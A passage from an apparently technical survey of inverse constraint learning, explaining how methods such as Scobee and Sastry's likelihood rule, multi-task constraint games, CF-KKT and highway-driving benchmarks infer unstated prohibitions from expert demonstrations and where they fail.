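Chou and colleagues also tested the method with people, who steered a simulated car around a box and between some trees. To allow for imperfect steering, the researchers treated paths that improved on the driver's efficiency by more than 10% as certainly unsafe, and gave paths closer to the driver's efficiency a lower probability of being unsafe. As they expected, the resulting map was less accurate than those from their other experiments.

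When several maps fit the demonstrations, this method has no general way to determine which is most likely. To favour one, the user has to choose a preference, such as for forbidden areas without ragged edges. Scobee and Sastry instead rank possible constraints by how probable each would make the demonstrated behaviour.

### How likely a path is

This ranking needs a probability for every path. Scobee and Sastry use a model from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

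$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')} .$$

Here $\xi$ is a path, $R(\xi)$ is its total reward, and $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials for all possible paths, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Many other models would match the average features of the paths people take, such as how many miles they drive on local roads. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning it adds no preferences beyond those the data require. They tested it on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips the model had not seen, its most likely route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on only 53% of trips, so even a good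 model of what people want leaves much of their behaviour unexplained.

Suppose there are four ways across a room, and the reward is higher for shorter paths. The walkers go around the middle of the room on the left or the right. Nobody walks straight across or takes the long way along the walls.

| Path | Reward | Exponential of the reward | Probability if nothing is forbidden | Did anyone take it? |
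|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | −2 | 0.1353 | 66.5% | No |
| Around on the left | −3 | 0.0498 | 24.5% | Yes |
| Around on the right | −4 | 0.0183 | 9.0% | Yes |
| Along the walls | −9 | 0.0001 | 0.06% | No |

Forbidding a path removes it from the sum $Z$ and so makes the remaining paths more likely. Write $Z(C)$ for the sum over the paths that a constraint $C$ still allows. If there are $N$ independent demonstrations and $C$ allows all of them, their joint probability is

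$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)} .$$

If $C$ forbids even one of the demonstrated paths, the probability is zero.

Each fraction's numerator is the same for every constraint, so the best constraint is the one with the smallest $Z(C)$. If the paths that $C$ forbids had a combined probability of $q$ without the constraint, then $Z(C)=(1-q)Z$, and each demonstration becomes $1/(1-q)$ times as likely. Scobee and Sastry's rule is therefore to choose the constraint that forbids paths with the largest combined probability, without forbidding any path that someone took. Over $N$ demonstrations, the likelihood grows by a factor of $1/(1-q)^N$, the reciprocal of the chance that unconstrained people would have avoided the forbidden paths every time.

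In the example, forbidding the straight path makes each demonstration 2.98 times as likely, and forbidding the path along the walls makes each one only 1.0006 times as likely. Over ten walks, the first constraint makes the record about 56,000 times as likely, and the second makes it less than 1% more likely. The walls might be off limits, perhaps because of wet paint, but the walkers would have stayed away from them anyway.

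These figures depend on how closely people follow the reward. Forbidding the straight path multiplies each demonstration's likelihood by 3, but it would multiply it by 7.5 if every reward were twice as large, and by 2 if every reward were half as large. Scobee and Sastry assume that their starting reward already has the right scale.

### Choosing constraints one at a time

If any constraint were allowed, the rule would always forbid everything that nobody did, since that removes the most probability. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple constraints, each of which forbids one place, one type of move or one feature of the environment. For each candidate, the algorithm calculates what share of walks would break it if nothing were forbidden. It discards any candidate that a demonstration breaks and, from the rest, adds the one with the largest share. Then it recalculates the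 probabilities with that constraint in place and looks for the next one.

A greedy algorithm, which takes the best option at each step, can miss the best combination of constraints. But Scobee and Sastry prove that, however many constraints it picks, they remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

After choosing each constraint, the algorithm uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's predictions are from the paths people took. It stops when the best remaining constraint would reduce this distance by no more than a set threshold, 0.1 in the main experiments. In this model, the reduction is the logarithm of the factor by which the constraint multiplies each demonstration's likelihood. If the logarithm is natural, a constraint has to make each demonstration about 10.5% more likely, which means that unconstrained people would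 have broken it on at least 9.5% of walks.

The straight path easily passes this test, but the path along the walls fails it. More data would not change that, because the threshold applies to the gain per demonstration, which stays the same however many people walk across the room. If nobody had gone along the walls in about 5,000 walks, that would be reasonable evidence that something kept them away, but the algorithm would still not forbid that path. The threshold prevents the algorithm from adding trivial constraints, but it also makes it miss any real prohibition that people would rarely have wanted to break.

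### A forbidden move that nobody wanted to make

Scobee and Sastry's first experiment used simulated walkers on a 9-by-9 grid. The walkers started in the bottom-left corner and had to reach the bottom-right corner by a short path, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions. The researchers forbade some cells, some types of move and one of two coloured features that marked certain cells. They then generated 100 demonstrations and gave the algorithm a version of the grid without the prohibitions.

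The algorithm first identified the forbidden feature, then a forbidden move, and then forbidden cells. All six constraints it chose were real, but it missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so a walker would hardly ever have had a reason to make that move, and the algorithm attributed its absence from 100 demonstrations to low reward.

That inference is correct given the data, even though the move was forbidden. If an action was never worth taking, the method will find no constraint against it, even when the action is absent from the expert's record and the expert would refuse it under any circumstances. To detect the ban, researchers would need demonstrations with a different goal, such as one in the top-left corner.

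Scobee and Sastry also varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold. More demonstrations reduced the number of false constraints the algorithm chose, and a lower threshold increased it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the data closely but many of its constraints were wrong, so a close fit is weak evidence that the constraints are real.

This was a favourable test, because the simulated walkers chose their paths as the algorithm assumed. The researchers also knew the true constraints, so they could see that 0.1 was a good threshold. Someone who studies tacit avoidance doesn't have the true constraints to tune the threshold on.

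### Sixteen people and a coffee spill

The second experiment used real people. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot square and first learned a reward from recordings of people crossing the empty space. As expected, people preferred short paths. Scobee and Sastry then gave the algorithm the paths that the 16 volunteers took when the obstacle was there.

The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor but missed some of its cells and added three that were not part of it. The missed cells matter less than they might seem to because, once the algorithm had forbidden some of the obstacle's cells, its model predicted that few people would reach the rest. Forbidding more cells therefore improved the fit very little. A lower threshold might have added the missed cells, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added more false ones.

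Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examines the three false cells more closely. These cells shifted the predicted walks towards the left of the obstacle, and the predictions matched the volunteers' paths better than those based on the obstacle's true position. Scobee suggests that something missing from the model had influenced the walkers. Perhaps people preferred to pass on the left. The model's reward covered only distance, so the algorithm could represent such a preference only by forbidding cells.

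Chance is another possible explanation. If unconstrained people would enter a certain cell on 9.5% of walks, the probability that none of 16 people enters it is about 20%, and the algorithm had many cells to choose from. The better fit doesn't rule out chance, because the algorithm selected those cells to improve the fit to these walks. A fairer test would check whether another 16 people also avoided them.

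The recordings appear to come from Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, since Scobee and Sastry thank four of them for sharing their data. In that study, 16 people walked to a goal across an empty floor, then to the same goal with a coffee spill in the way, and finally around a triangle. If the spill was the obstacle, people could easily have stepped in it, and someone in a hurry might have. That would make it a soft constraint, but Scobee and Sastry's method treats whatever it finds as an absolute limit. Fisac and colleagues also write that the walker "must avoid" the spill, so the volunteers may just have been following instructions.

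Fisac and colleagues interpreted the same detour differently. They wanted a small flying robot to keep out of people's way, and they modeled people as walking directly to their goals. When someone swerved around the spill, the robot treated its model of that person as unreliable, so it allowed for a wider range of movements and kept further away. In simulations using the recorded walks, it almost always kept a safe distance without inferring why the person had swerved.

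The triangular walk shows why it is sensible to be cautious when inferring why someone left the expected path. Its last leg led to a goal missing from the robot's model, and the robot's confidence in its predictions fell again. A hidden goal and a hidden obstacle can both cause such a departure, but a method that can only add constraints would have to explain either one with a forbidden area.

Inferring what people avoid was easier in the walking experiment than it would be with experts, because the observers also had recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. Those recordings showed what the walkers wanted and that they did not go around that spot out of habit. Records of expert work rarely include such a comparison.

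The obstacle was also visible, and any of the volunteers could have said what it was. This made it possible to check the algorithm's answer, but it means the experiment did not involve tacit knowledge. The algorithm's output was just a set of cells, which would have looked much the same if people had been walking around a hole or a valuable rug. Someone would still have had to look at the floor to find out what harm, if any, they were avoiding.

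### How a wrong reward creates a prohibition

A slightly wrong reward may have produced the three false cells, and a larger error could produce a much more convincing mistake. Suppose nothing in the example room is forbidden, but the floor along the straight path is unpleasantly sticky, so the path is worth −6 to the walkers. The observer does not know the floor is sticky and still assigns the path −2.

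With the true reward, only 3.5% of people would walk straight across, and the chance that none of 16 people does so is about 56%. The observer, using the wrong reward, calculates that this chance is about one in 40 million and concludes that something must forbid the path. Each additional person who avoided the path would make the observer more confident, until someone took it. The calculation is correct given the assumed reward, so the very small probability doesn't show that the reward itself is right.

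Inferring the reward from the same behaviour would not solve this without further assumptions because, as Scobee points out, a large enough negative reward keeps people out of an area just as a ban does. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) takes the reward as known for a similar reason. It also suggests that if the experts perform poorly, the method would find constraints that make their behaviour look optimal.

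The walking experiment avoided the worst of this problem by learning the reward separately, from walks without the obstacle. An observer of experts could perhaps estimate the reward in a similar way, from routine cases that experts agree are safe. But if those cases differ from dangerous ones in other ways, such as how tired or hurried people are, the estimate could still be wrong.

### When somebody breaks the rule

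Because a single violation rules a constraint out, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm could not have chosen any cell that even one of the 16 volunteers had stepped on. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* that a violated constraint would fit the data worse than no constraints at all. Scobee's thesis assumes that somebody has already discarded any walks that broke a rule. This may be reasonable for a small experiment, but when the rule is tacit, nobody knows which records to discard.

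Later methods relax this condition in several ways. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) allows for actions with uncertain results, such as a step on which the walker may slip. Its constraints limit the probability of entering a dangerous place, so a walker who takes a reasonable step and slips has not broken the rule. The method infers how much risk the experts were willing to accept by setting this limit as low as the demonstrations allow.

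The test used 100 simulated walks in which each step had a 10% chance of going in the wrong direction. The first five constraints the algorithm chose were real, but the sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the walks covered. The method is also still sensitive to careless individuals. Because the limit has to allow every choice in the record, one reckless step raises the level of risk that all the experts appear to accept.

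Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, relax the condition more directly. They train a neural network to score each combination of situation and action between 0 and 1, where a score near 0 means the combination is probably forbidden. A violation makes a path less likely, but no longer impossible. The algorithm alternates between finding good behaviour under the current scores and adjusting the scores to match the experts, an approach that Liu and colleagues describe as typical of the field.

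Suppose that 15 people in the example room walk around the middle and one walks straight across. Under the original rule, a ban on the straight path then has a likelihood of zero. If that path instead gets a score of 0.05, the whole record is more than 400,000 times as likely as it would be with no constraint, so the method can learn a rule that people sometimes break.

But this flexibility makes constraints harder to distinguish from low reward. Multiplying a path's probability weight by 0.05 has the same effect as lowering its reward by 3 points, from −2 to −5. In this room, a forbidden path that one person took is indistinguishable from a path that people merely disliked. Scobee and Sastry's strict condition avoided this ambiguity, but only by assuming that experts never break a constraint.

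Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, infer constraints from groups of demonstrations that somebody has ranked, which adds information from outside the behaviour itself. Their method can account for some violations being worse than others, and in their experiments it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods. Rankings may suit tacit knowledge, since an experienced nurse might recognise that one group of cases went worse than another without being able to say why. Researchers would still have to check that the nurse was ranking the cases by harm and not, for example, by how efficiently the staff had worked.

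## A robot in a maze: telling the forbidden from the untried

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a ban because breaking it would not have helped any simulated walker. A more flexible learner can make the opposite mistake and forbid a move only because nobody had a reason to make it. In both cases, the move was never both possible and worth making, so its absence doesn't show whether it was forbidden.

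In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) tackle this problem by observing experts who do several tasks under the same constraint. In one of their examples, a guest in a kitchen should not break the plates, whether making toast or washing up. An observer who watches only the toast-making sees that the guest never goes near the sink, and may conclude that the sink is off limits. Watching the washing-up as well shows that the sink is allowed, while the guest breaks no plates in either task.

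### A game between two players

Kim and colleagues treat inverse constraint learning as a game between two parts of an algorithm. The policy player controls a robot and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward within the current constraint. The constraint player compares the robot's behaviour with the expert's and picks the constraint that best separates them, by giving the robot's behaviour a high penalty and the expert's a low one. The policy player then repeats its search under the new constraint.

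The courier always rides around the yard. In the first round nothing is off limits, so the policy player rides through the yard, and the constraint player then puts a cost on that route. In the next round the policy player might try a footpath that the courier also never uses, and the constraint player adds a cost there. The rounds continue until the policy player can't earn more reward than the courier without incurring more cost than the courier does.

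In symbols, let $J(\pi,f)$ be the expected total of some quantity $f$ when the robot follows policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. Round $i$ consists of two steps:

$$\pi_i=\arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi,r)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ J(\pi,c_i)\le J(\pi_E,c_i), \qquad c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big[J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big].$$

The second step leaves out a term that keeps the constraint from changing too much between rounds. The sum in this step covers all the rounds so far, so the constraint has to account for every shortcut the policy player has tried, not only the latest.

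Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of these constraints leads to behaviour that earns as much reward as the expert's and incurs only slightly more of the true cost. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates and that the expert is safe, but the expert need not be optimal. In a test with experts whose actions included random errors, the method did not recover the exact constraint, yet the robot earned more reward than the experts and was just as safe. Being able to learn from imperfect experts is valuable because people rarely do anything optimally. But the guarantee covers only the robot's behaviour, which can be good even when the learned constraint is partly wrong.

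### Why one task forbids too much

With a single task, the constraint player can win too easily, because its best strategy is to forbid every place the expert did not visit. Researchers usually train the policy player to keep some randomness in its behaviour, so the robot occasionally enters every place it can reach, while the expert visits only a few. Suppose the robot spends 1% of its time in a corner that the expert never enters. Giving that corner a cost of 1 raises the robot's average cost by 0.01 per step and leaves the expert's unchanged. Adding a cost to any other place the expert did not visit also raises only the robot's average.

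This happens only if the constraint is flexible enough. In their single-task tests with a simulated four-legged robot, Kim and colleagues allowed only very simple constraints, either a speed limit or a straight boundary across the floor, and the method recovered both. Unlike a straight boundary, a neural network can follow the outline of everything the expert didn't do, and an observer rarely knows the shape of a tacit constraint well enough to rule out the network's answer.

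Another remedy is to distinguish between kinds of untaken actions. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) sort actions into three groups. The first contains actions the expert takes. The second contains actions the expert never takes although they would bring more reward, so they must violate the constraint. The third contains untaken actions that would bring no more reward. Yue and colleagues call these non-critical because the expert's behaviour gives no reason to forbid them. Actions the expert had no opportunity to take belong in this third group, and a report on the expert's record should list them as unknown.

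A robot has to act even when it can't tell the forbidden from the untried. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) look for a compromise between avoiding everything untried and pursuing reward despite possible danger. Their algorithm scores each action by combining its likely reward with an assessment of how safe the resulting situations are. That may be a sensible way to act, but an observer can't use it to determine whether the expert was avoiding anything.

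### Ten routes through one maze

The main test of the multi-task method was a simulated maze. A four-legged robot started at the top or bottom of the left side and had to reach one of ten goals in the rightmost column, each a separate task. The robot could walk through the walls, but every step inside one carried a penalty of 1.

This design provides both parts of an opportunity. The walls were not solid, so cutting through them was possible and avoiding them was a real choice. The goals differed, so different shortcuts were worth taking in different tasks. With only one goal, there would have been no more reason to enter a wall in a far corner than to cross the floor around it.

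The experts were programs that knew where the walls were. The learner received recordings of their routes and the reward for each task but never interacted with the real maze. All ten tasks had to share one constraint, and the constraint player could choose only among constraints that every expert satisfied.

When Kim and colleagues trained a network on one task, it learned walls that did not exist and would have stopped the robot from completing more than half of the tasks. A network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the layout. The robot matched the experts' reward and safety after the first round of the game, but the learned map took longer to become accurate. Behaviour that looks as safe as an expert's is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the expert's constraint.

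The researchers also trained ten networks separately, one for each task, and combined their scores by taking the average or the maximum. Neither method produced a usable map, probably because each network marks as forbidden whatever its own expert didn't do. Suppose every network gives a score of 1 to places its expert never entered and 0 to the rest, and three of the ten experts used a certain corridor. The corridor's average score is 0.7, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it is marked as a wall. Averaging keeps open only the places that at least half of the experts used, and taking the maximum keeps open only the places that all ten used.

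Combining the ten networks amounts to taking a vote, although most of them were trained on no data about the corridor. Pooling the data first avoids this, because one expert who walks down the corridor shows that it is open, and the shared constraint has to allow that path. An analyst who inferred a list of forbidden actions from each hospital's records and then took a majority vote would repeat the mistake. But with pooled data, one careless expert who cut through a wall could make the shared constraint treat that wall as open.

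Other researchers have used the method to train functions that keep a controlled system within safe states (*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, 2025). In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show that the constraint such methods learn covers both the walls and every situation from which hitting a wall has become unavoidable.

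### How many tasks would be enough

Kim and colleagues also work out when demonstrations would identify the constraint exactly, meaning that the data could single out one explanation among its rivals. Let $\rho_i(s,a)$ be how often expert $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $c^*(s,a)$ be the true cost of doing so. In their setup costs can be negative, so safe steps can offset risky ones, and the limit on the total is zero. An expert who presses against the constraint uses up exactly what it allows:

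$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_i(s,a)\,c^*(s,a)=0, \qquad i=1,\dots,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| .$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible state-action pairs. Each pair has one unknown cost, and each expert supplies one equation. With as many suitably different experts as pairs, the equations determine the constraint except for its overall scale.

The experts are suitably different only if none of them behaves like a mixture of the others. Each must also be optimal for their own task, and the constraint must be what stops them from getting more reward. An expert whose best route never comes near a wall would take the same route without the walls, so their behavior provides no equation.

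These conditions are demanding. The program that planned the experts' routes divided the maze into a 10-by-10 grid. With four directions of movement, that makes 400 pairs of cell and direction, so exact recovery would take 400 suitably different experts. Ten tasks were enough for an approximate map, presumably because the network gave neighbouring points similar scores and so did not have to learn each pair separately.

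Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery of the constraint the wrong goal for realistic problems, because a robot only needs the constraint to be right in the places where it would otherwise go. That is reasonable for someone building a robot, but someone who wants to know what harm an expert avoids has a different problem, because a constraint can be good enough to act on and still be wrong about where the danger is.

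They therefore offer a weaker guarantee, for tasks drawn at random from the same distribution as those the learner has already seen. The number of tasks $K$ has to be at least proportional to

$$\frac{(2T)^2}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in a task, $\eta$ is the permitted error, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate constraints and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. If $K$ is large enough, the robot will, on average, be nearly as safe as the expert on new tasks and earn nearly as much reward. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many tasks.

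Ten tasks leave room for mistakes, by the same arithmetic as for the courier's trips. If a candidate constraint puts a false wall across a route that experts need in 10% of tasks, ten tasks have about a 35% chance of not exposing it. A flexible learner also considers many constraints, so some false ones will go undetected by chance. With 1,000 such candidates, it takes 94 tasks to be 95% sure of ruling them all out.

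These guarantees also apply to an average over tasks. A rare emergency contributes little to that average, even though it may be when the constraint matters most.

### What a road or a hospital could supply

Nobody can assign ten goals to every surgeon, but the variation in ordinary work can serve the same purpose. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, point out that drivers have different routes and preferences but share constraints such as keeping a proper distance. If no driver enters a side street, perhaps nobody lives there, but if its residents all take a longer route home rather than use the nearest entrance, something about that entrance is probably keeping them out.

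Unlike Kim and colleagues, Lindner and colleagues don't assume that the observer knows each driver's reward. Their method treats any mixture of safe behaviours as safe, and they prove that without knowing the rewards an observer can't certify anything else as safe. Suppose one safe driver spends 2% of the time in the bus lane and another spends 6%. The observer can certify 4%, but not 8% or even 1%, because nothing in the data shows whether the danger lies in using the lane too much or too little.

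So an observer who knows nothing about rewards can't tell the forbidden from the untried, because only the reward determines whether an option would have served the task. Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly at a new task. That is true, but their own method avoids the problem only by assuming that the reward for every task is known.

Observing several tasks can also help distinguish a constraint from a penalty. Lindner and colleagues prove that adding the same penalty to every task's reward can't always reproduce the effect of a shared constraint. Suppose a rule lets the courier cross the yard on one trip in ten. A penalty would produce that behaviour only if it made crossing and going around equally attractive, so it would have to equal the gain from crossing. If crossing gains 1 point with letters and 3 with hot meals, the penalty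 would have to be 1 for letters and 3 for meals. An observer who needs a different penalty for each task therefore has some reason to suspect a constraint.

In medicine, patients' preferences could provide some of the variety. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* proposes cancer treatment as a future application, since some patients accept severe side effects to live longer and others prefer gentler treatment, but toxicity limits apply to both. If even the patients who would accept almost any side effect never receive more than a certain dose, patient preference is unlikely to explain that limit.

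So far the method has worked only on small grids. In one test, a simulated expert who liked grass and another who liked rocks each provided ten paths across a 6-by-6 grid with some forbidden water tiles. The method found the water, but it also marked ordinary tiles as forbidden because neither expert had visited them. More demonstrations reduced such errors at first, but then the error rate levelled off, as one would expect if the extra paths mostly repeated earlier ones. Repeated paths add little coverage, which is the share of possible situations and actions that the demonstrations include.

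The inference is also harder in real tasks than in the maze. Kim and colleagues assume that every task has the same constraint and that actions have the same effects in each. Both assumptions fail for patients, because a treatment that is safe for one may be dangerous for another. Circumstances that experts can't influence, such as the weather or the number of admissions, may add to the difficulty. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which two experts are enough to identify a reward, but also reports a negative result for problems that include such outside variables.

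People also choose their tasks. A driver may turn down a job because the only route is dangerous, and a surgeon may refer the riskiest patients elsewhere. The record then lacks the cases where a tacit harm is most likely, and collecting more of the same records won't supply them.

Demonstrations of more tasks don't distinguish harm from habit either, since drivers taught by the same instructor might all avoid the same harmless junction wherever they are going.

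### Requesting the most useful demonstration

An observer who can ask for demonstrations can choose a useful task instead of waiting for one to arise. To learn whether the courier avoids the yard, the observer could ask for a delivery to a house on its far side. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate this choice for robots.

Their algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the constraint at every point and how uncertain each estimate is. The algorithm draws several plausible boundaries for the forbidden region from the demonstrations so far. It finds the most uncertain point on each boundary, then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should touch the boundary near that point. The demonstrator provides the path, the algorithm updates the model, and the process repeats.

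Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For three differently shaped obstacles and a simulated vehicle that steers like a unicycle, their method classified 99.6% to 100% of test points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random requests. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%. Most of the errors their method avoided were near the edges of the obstacles, where an observer most needs the map to be right. They also report better results on a robot arm with seven joints, but give no percentages.

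The method assumes that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning no small change to the path would improve it without breaking a constraint. It also assumes that the observer knows what the demonstrator is optimizing, which in these tests was a short, smooth path. An optimization program produced the simulated demonstrations, so both assumptions held by design. A person who takes a wide turn out of caution or inattention would cause the algorithm to infer the wrong boundary.

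The method also raises a safety problem, because the algorithm has to choose starting points near a boundary it doesn't yet know. Qiu and colleagues required only an estimated 55% chance that a starting point was safe, or 30% for some of the points. That is harmless in a simulation, but nobody could ask a surgeon to begin an operation with those odds. With people, the idea is better suited to simulators and stopped scenes, where researchers could choose the next scene to make the avoided option as tempting as possible.

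### Generating the better-paying alternative

If nobody can safely request the missing demonstration, a computer can generate the behaviour that the expert passed up. Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations and makes 64 random variations of each. A learned model of the robot's movement predicts where each variation would lead. The method then scores each variation by adding its predicted reward to an estimate of the reward the robot could still get afterwards, so that a variation doesn't score well just because it gains a little before ending in a bad position. It keeps the variations that score higher than the expert's behaviour.

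Zhang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, every variation the method keeps breaks the constraint somewhere. If one didn't, the expert could have switched to it, carried on as well as possible from there, and earned more reward. The proof assumes that the expert's behaviour is the best possible overall, and that the model and the estimate of later reward are exact. None of these assumptions is likely to hold in practice, so the team checked the selected variations against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. In each task, at least 92% of them contained a violation.

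KKT stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution available under constraints. Roughly, if a small change to that solution would bring more reward, some limit must prevent it. CF-KKT applies these conditions to the expert's behaviour to judge how close the expert comes to the limit.

Both parts of the method are necessary. When Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint on the generated alternatives alone, it rejected every step in a separate set of robot behaviour, the same mistake as forbidding everything untried. When they used the optimality conditions alone, it allowed too much in four of the five tasks. With both, the share of steps it allowed differed from the correct share by an average of 12 percentage points.

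The researchers also tested CF-KKT on four simple mazes with forbidden regions of different shapes. They measured the overlap between the true and inferred regions, where 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs examples of behaviour that may be unsafe.

In the five robot tasks, they trained robots with the learned constraints and counted how many steps out of 1,000 broke the true constraint. The last two columns of the table show the results when a learned approximation replaced the known reward.

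| What the hidden constraint limits | ICSDICE | CF-KKT, reward known | CF-KKT, reward learned from its values and slopes | CF-KKT, reward learned from its values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a four-legged robot | 87.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Joint movement of a four-legged robot | 82.3 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 89.4 |
| Foot angle of a hopping robot | 110.6 | 17.6 | 37.3 | 65.1 |
| Position of a running robot | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51.1 | 133.5 |
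| Speed of a walking robot | 170.1 | 74.3 | 100.2 | 138.0 |

When the reward was known, CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE in every task, although it learned the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. However, the robots' later training used data that might include violations, after the learned constraint had filtered it.

The learned-reward results are less encouraging than they look, because they relied on data that nobody has for a surgeon. Zhang and colleagues trained the approximation on the true reward's values and, in the better version, on its slopes, meaning how the reward changes with small changes in the robot's state and actions. Learning the reward from the surgeon's behaviour would be much harder, because the method depends on what the surgeon would prefer without the constraint. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement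 Learning* (2023), a reward inferred from constrained experts carries over to new constraints only if the data determine it up to a constant.

Like the earlier methods, CF-KKT can misclassify a habit as a constraint. And because it only varies what experts already do, it can't reveal much about a treatment that none of them has come close to trying.

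## Following distance and speed on the highway

Most experienced drivers keep a certain distance from the vehicle in front, but few could say how many metres it is. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of a limit that people follow without stating it. Drivers settle on a top speed and a smallest gap that depend on the traffic, the weather, the rules of the road and social norms. Highways are a good place to look for such limits because researchers have turned drone footage of German highways into highD, a record of how each vehicle moved. Two teams have used highD to infer limits on speed or following distance.

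### A limit that the researchers chose

Liu and colleagues needed known constraints to compare methods for learning them. Nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers obey, so the researchers ruled out using the recorded drivers as experts and chose two limits themselves. In one version of the task, a car must not exceed 40 m/s (144 km/h). In the other, it must stay at least 20 m from other vehicles.

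The researchers cut the recordings into 3,041 short scenarios. In each one, a program drives one of the cars while the surrounding traffic moves as it did in the recording. The car has to reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting anything. The researchers trained an artificial expert to obey the limit and kept its successful trips as demonstrations. They then used each method to infer the limit from these trips and train a new driver, and counted the trips on which that driver broke the real limit.

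| Method | How it learns the limit | Trips over 40 m/s | Trips closer than 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | Lowers the reward for behaviour unlike the expert's | 14% | 19% |
| BC2L | Trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from its own driver's | 33% | 33% |
| MECL | Extends Scobee and Sastry's likelihood rule to continuous movement | 31% | 41% |
| VICRL | Uses the same likelihood approach, but learns a range of plausible limits | 24% | 31% |

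These are poor results for a task with an exact answer. GACL had the fewest violations, but its car often left the road and earned much less reward than the others. The rates also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 9 to 17 percentage points.

The limits of 40 m/s and 20 m have little to do with safe driving. At 30 m/s, roughly the average speed in highD, a car covers 20 m in two-thirds of a second, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would travel 45 m before braking. Liu and colleagues tried stricter limits. A 60 m gap would have matched the usual advice to stay two seconds behind, but even the program that was given the rule could keep that gap only by frequently driving off the road. Speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s didn't work because many of the recorded cars were already going faster when the scenario began, so the program had broken the rule before it could act. The researchers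 settled on 40 m/s and 20 m because a program that wasn't given these limits tended to break them, and one that was could still drive reasonably well.

The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can recover a simple rule from a program trained to obey it. The demonstrations contain no human driver's knowledge, tacit or otherwise. The results are still a rough upper bound on how well a method would recover human drivers' limits, which should be harder, for example because people break their own rules. When Liu and colleagues mixed violations into the demonstrations of a simulated robot, the learned behaviour got worse as the share of violations rose.

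They also compared the methods on small grid maps, where they could look at the learned constraint directly. As in Kim and colleagues' maze, methods could behave well without learning the correct constraint. Most matched the expert well but marked too large an area as forbidden.

### The gap that real drivers kept

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* uses the recorded drivers as experts. The researchers took about 100 trips from one highD scenario and looked for a limit that depends on a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front.

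Their method allows for drivers who occasionally break the limit. It gives every combination of speed and distance a penalty between 0 and 1, and requires the average total penalty per trip to stay within a fixed allowance, which was 0.1 for the highway. If each moment of tailgating has a penalty of 1, and two drivers out of 100 tailgate for five moments each while the rest never do, the average is 10/100, or 0.1. The method can therefore treat tailgating as forbidden even though two drivers did it, which Scobee and Sastry's original rule could not do.

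The researchers call this a soft constraint, but like the courier's limit on average cost, it isn't a soft cost. To find it, they alternate between training a simulated driver and raising the cost of what that driver does, much as in Kim and colleagues' game. As the simulated driver improves, some of its trips start to look like real ones. Raising the cost of those trips would make normal driving seem forbidden, so the method gives them little or no weight.

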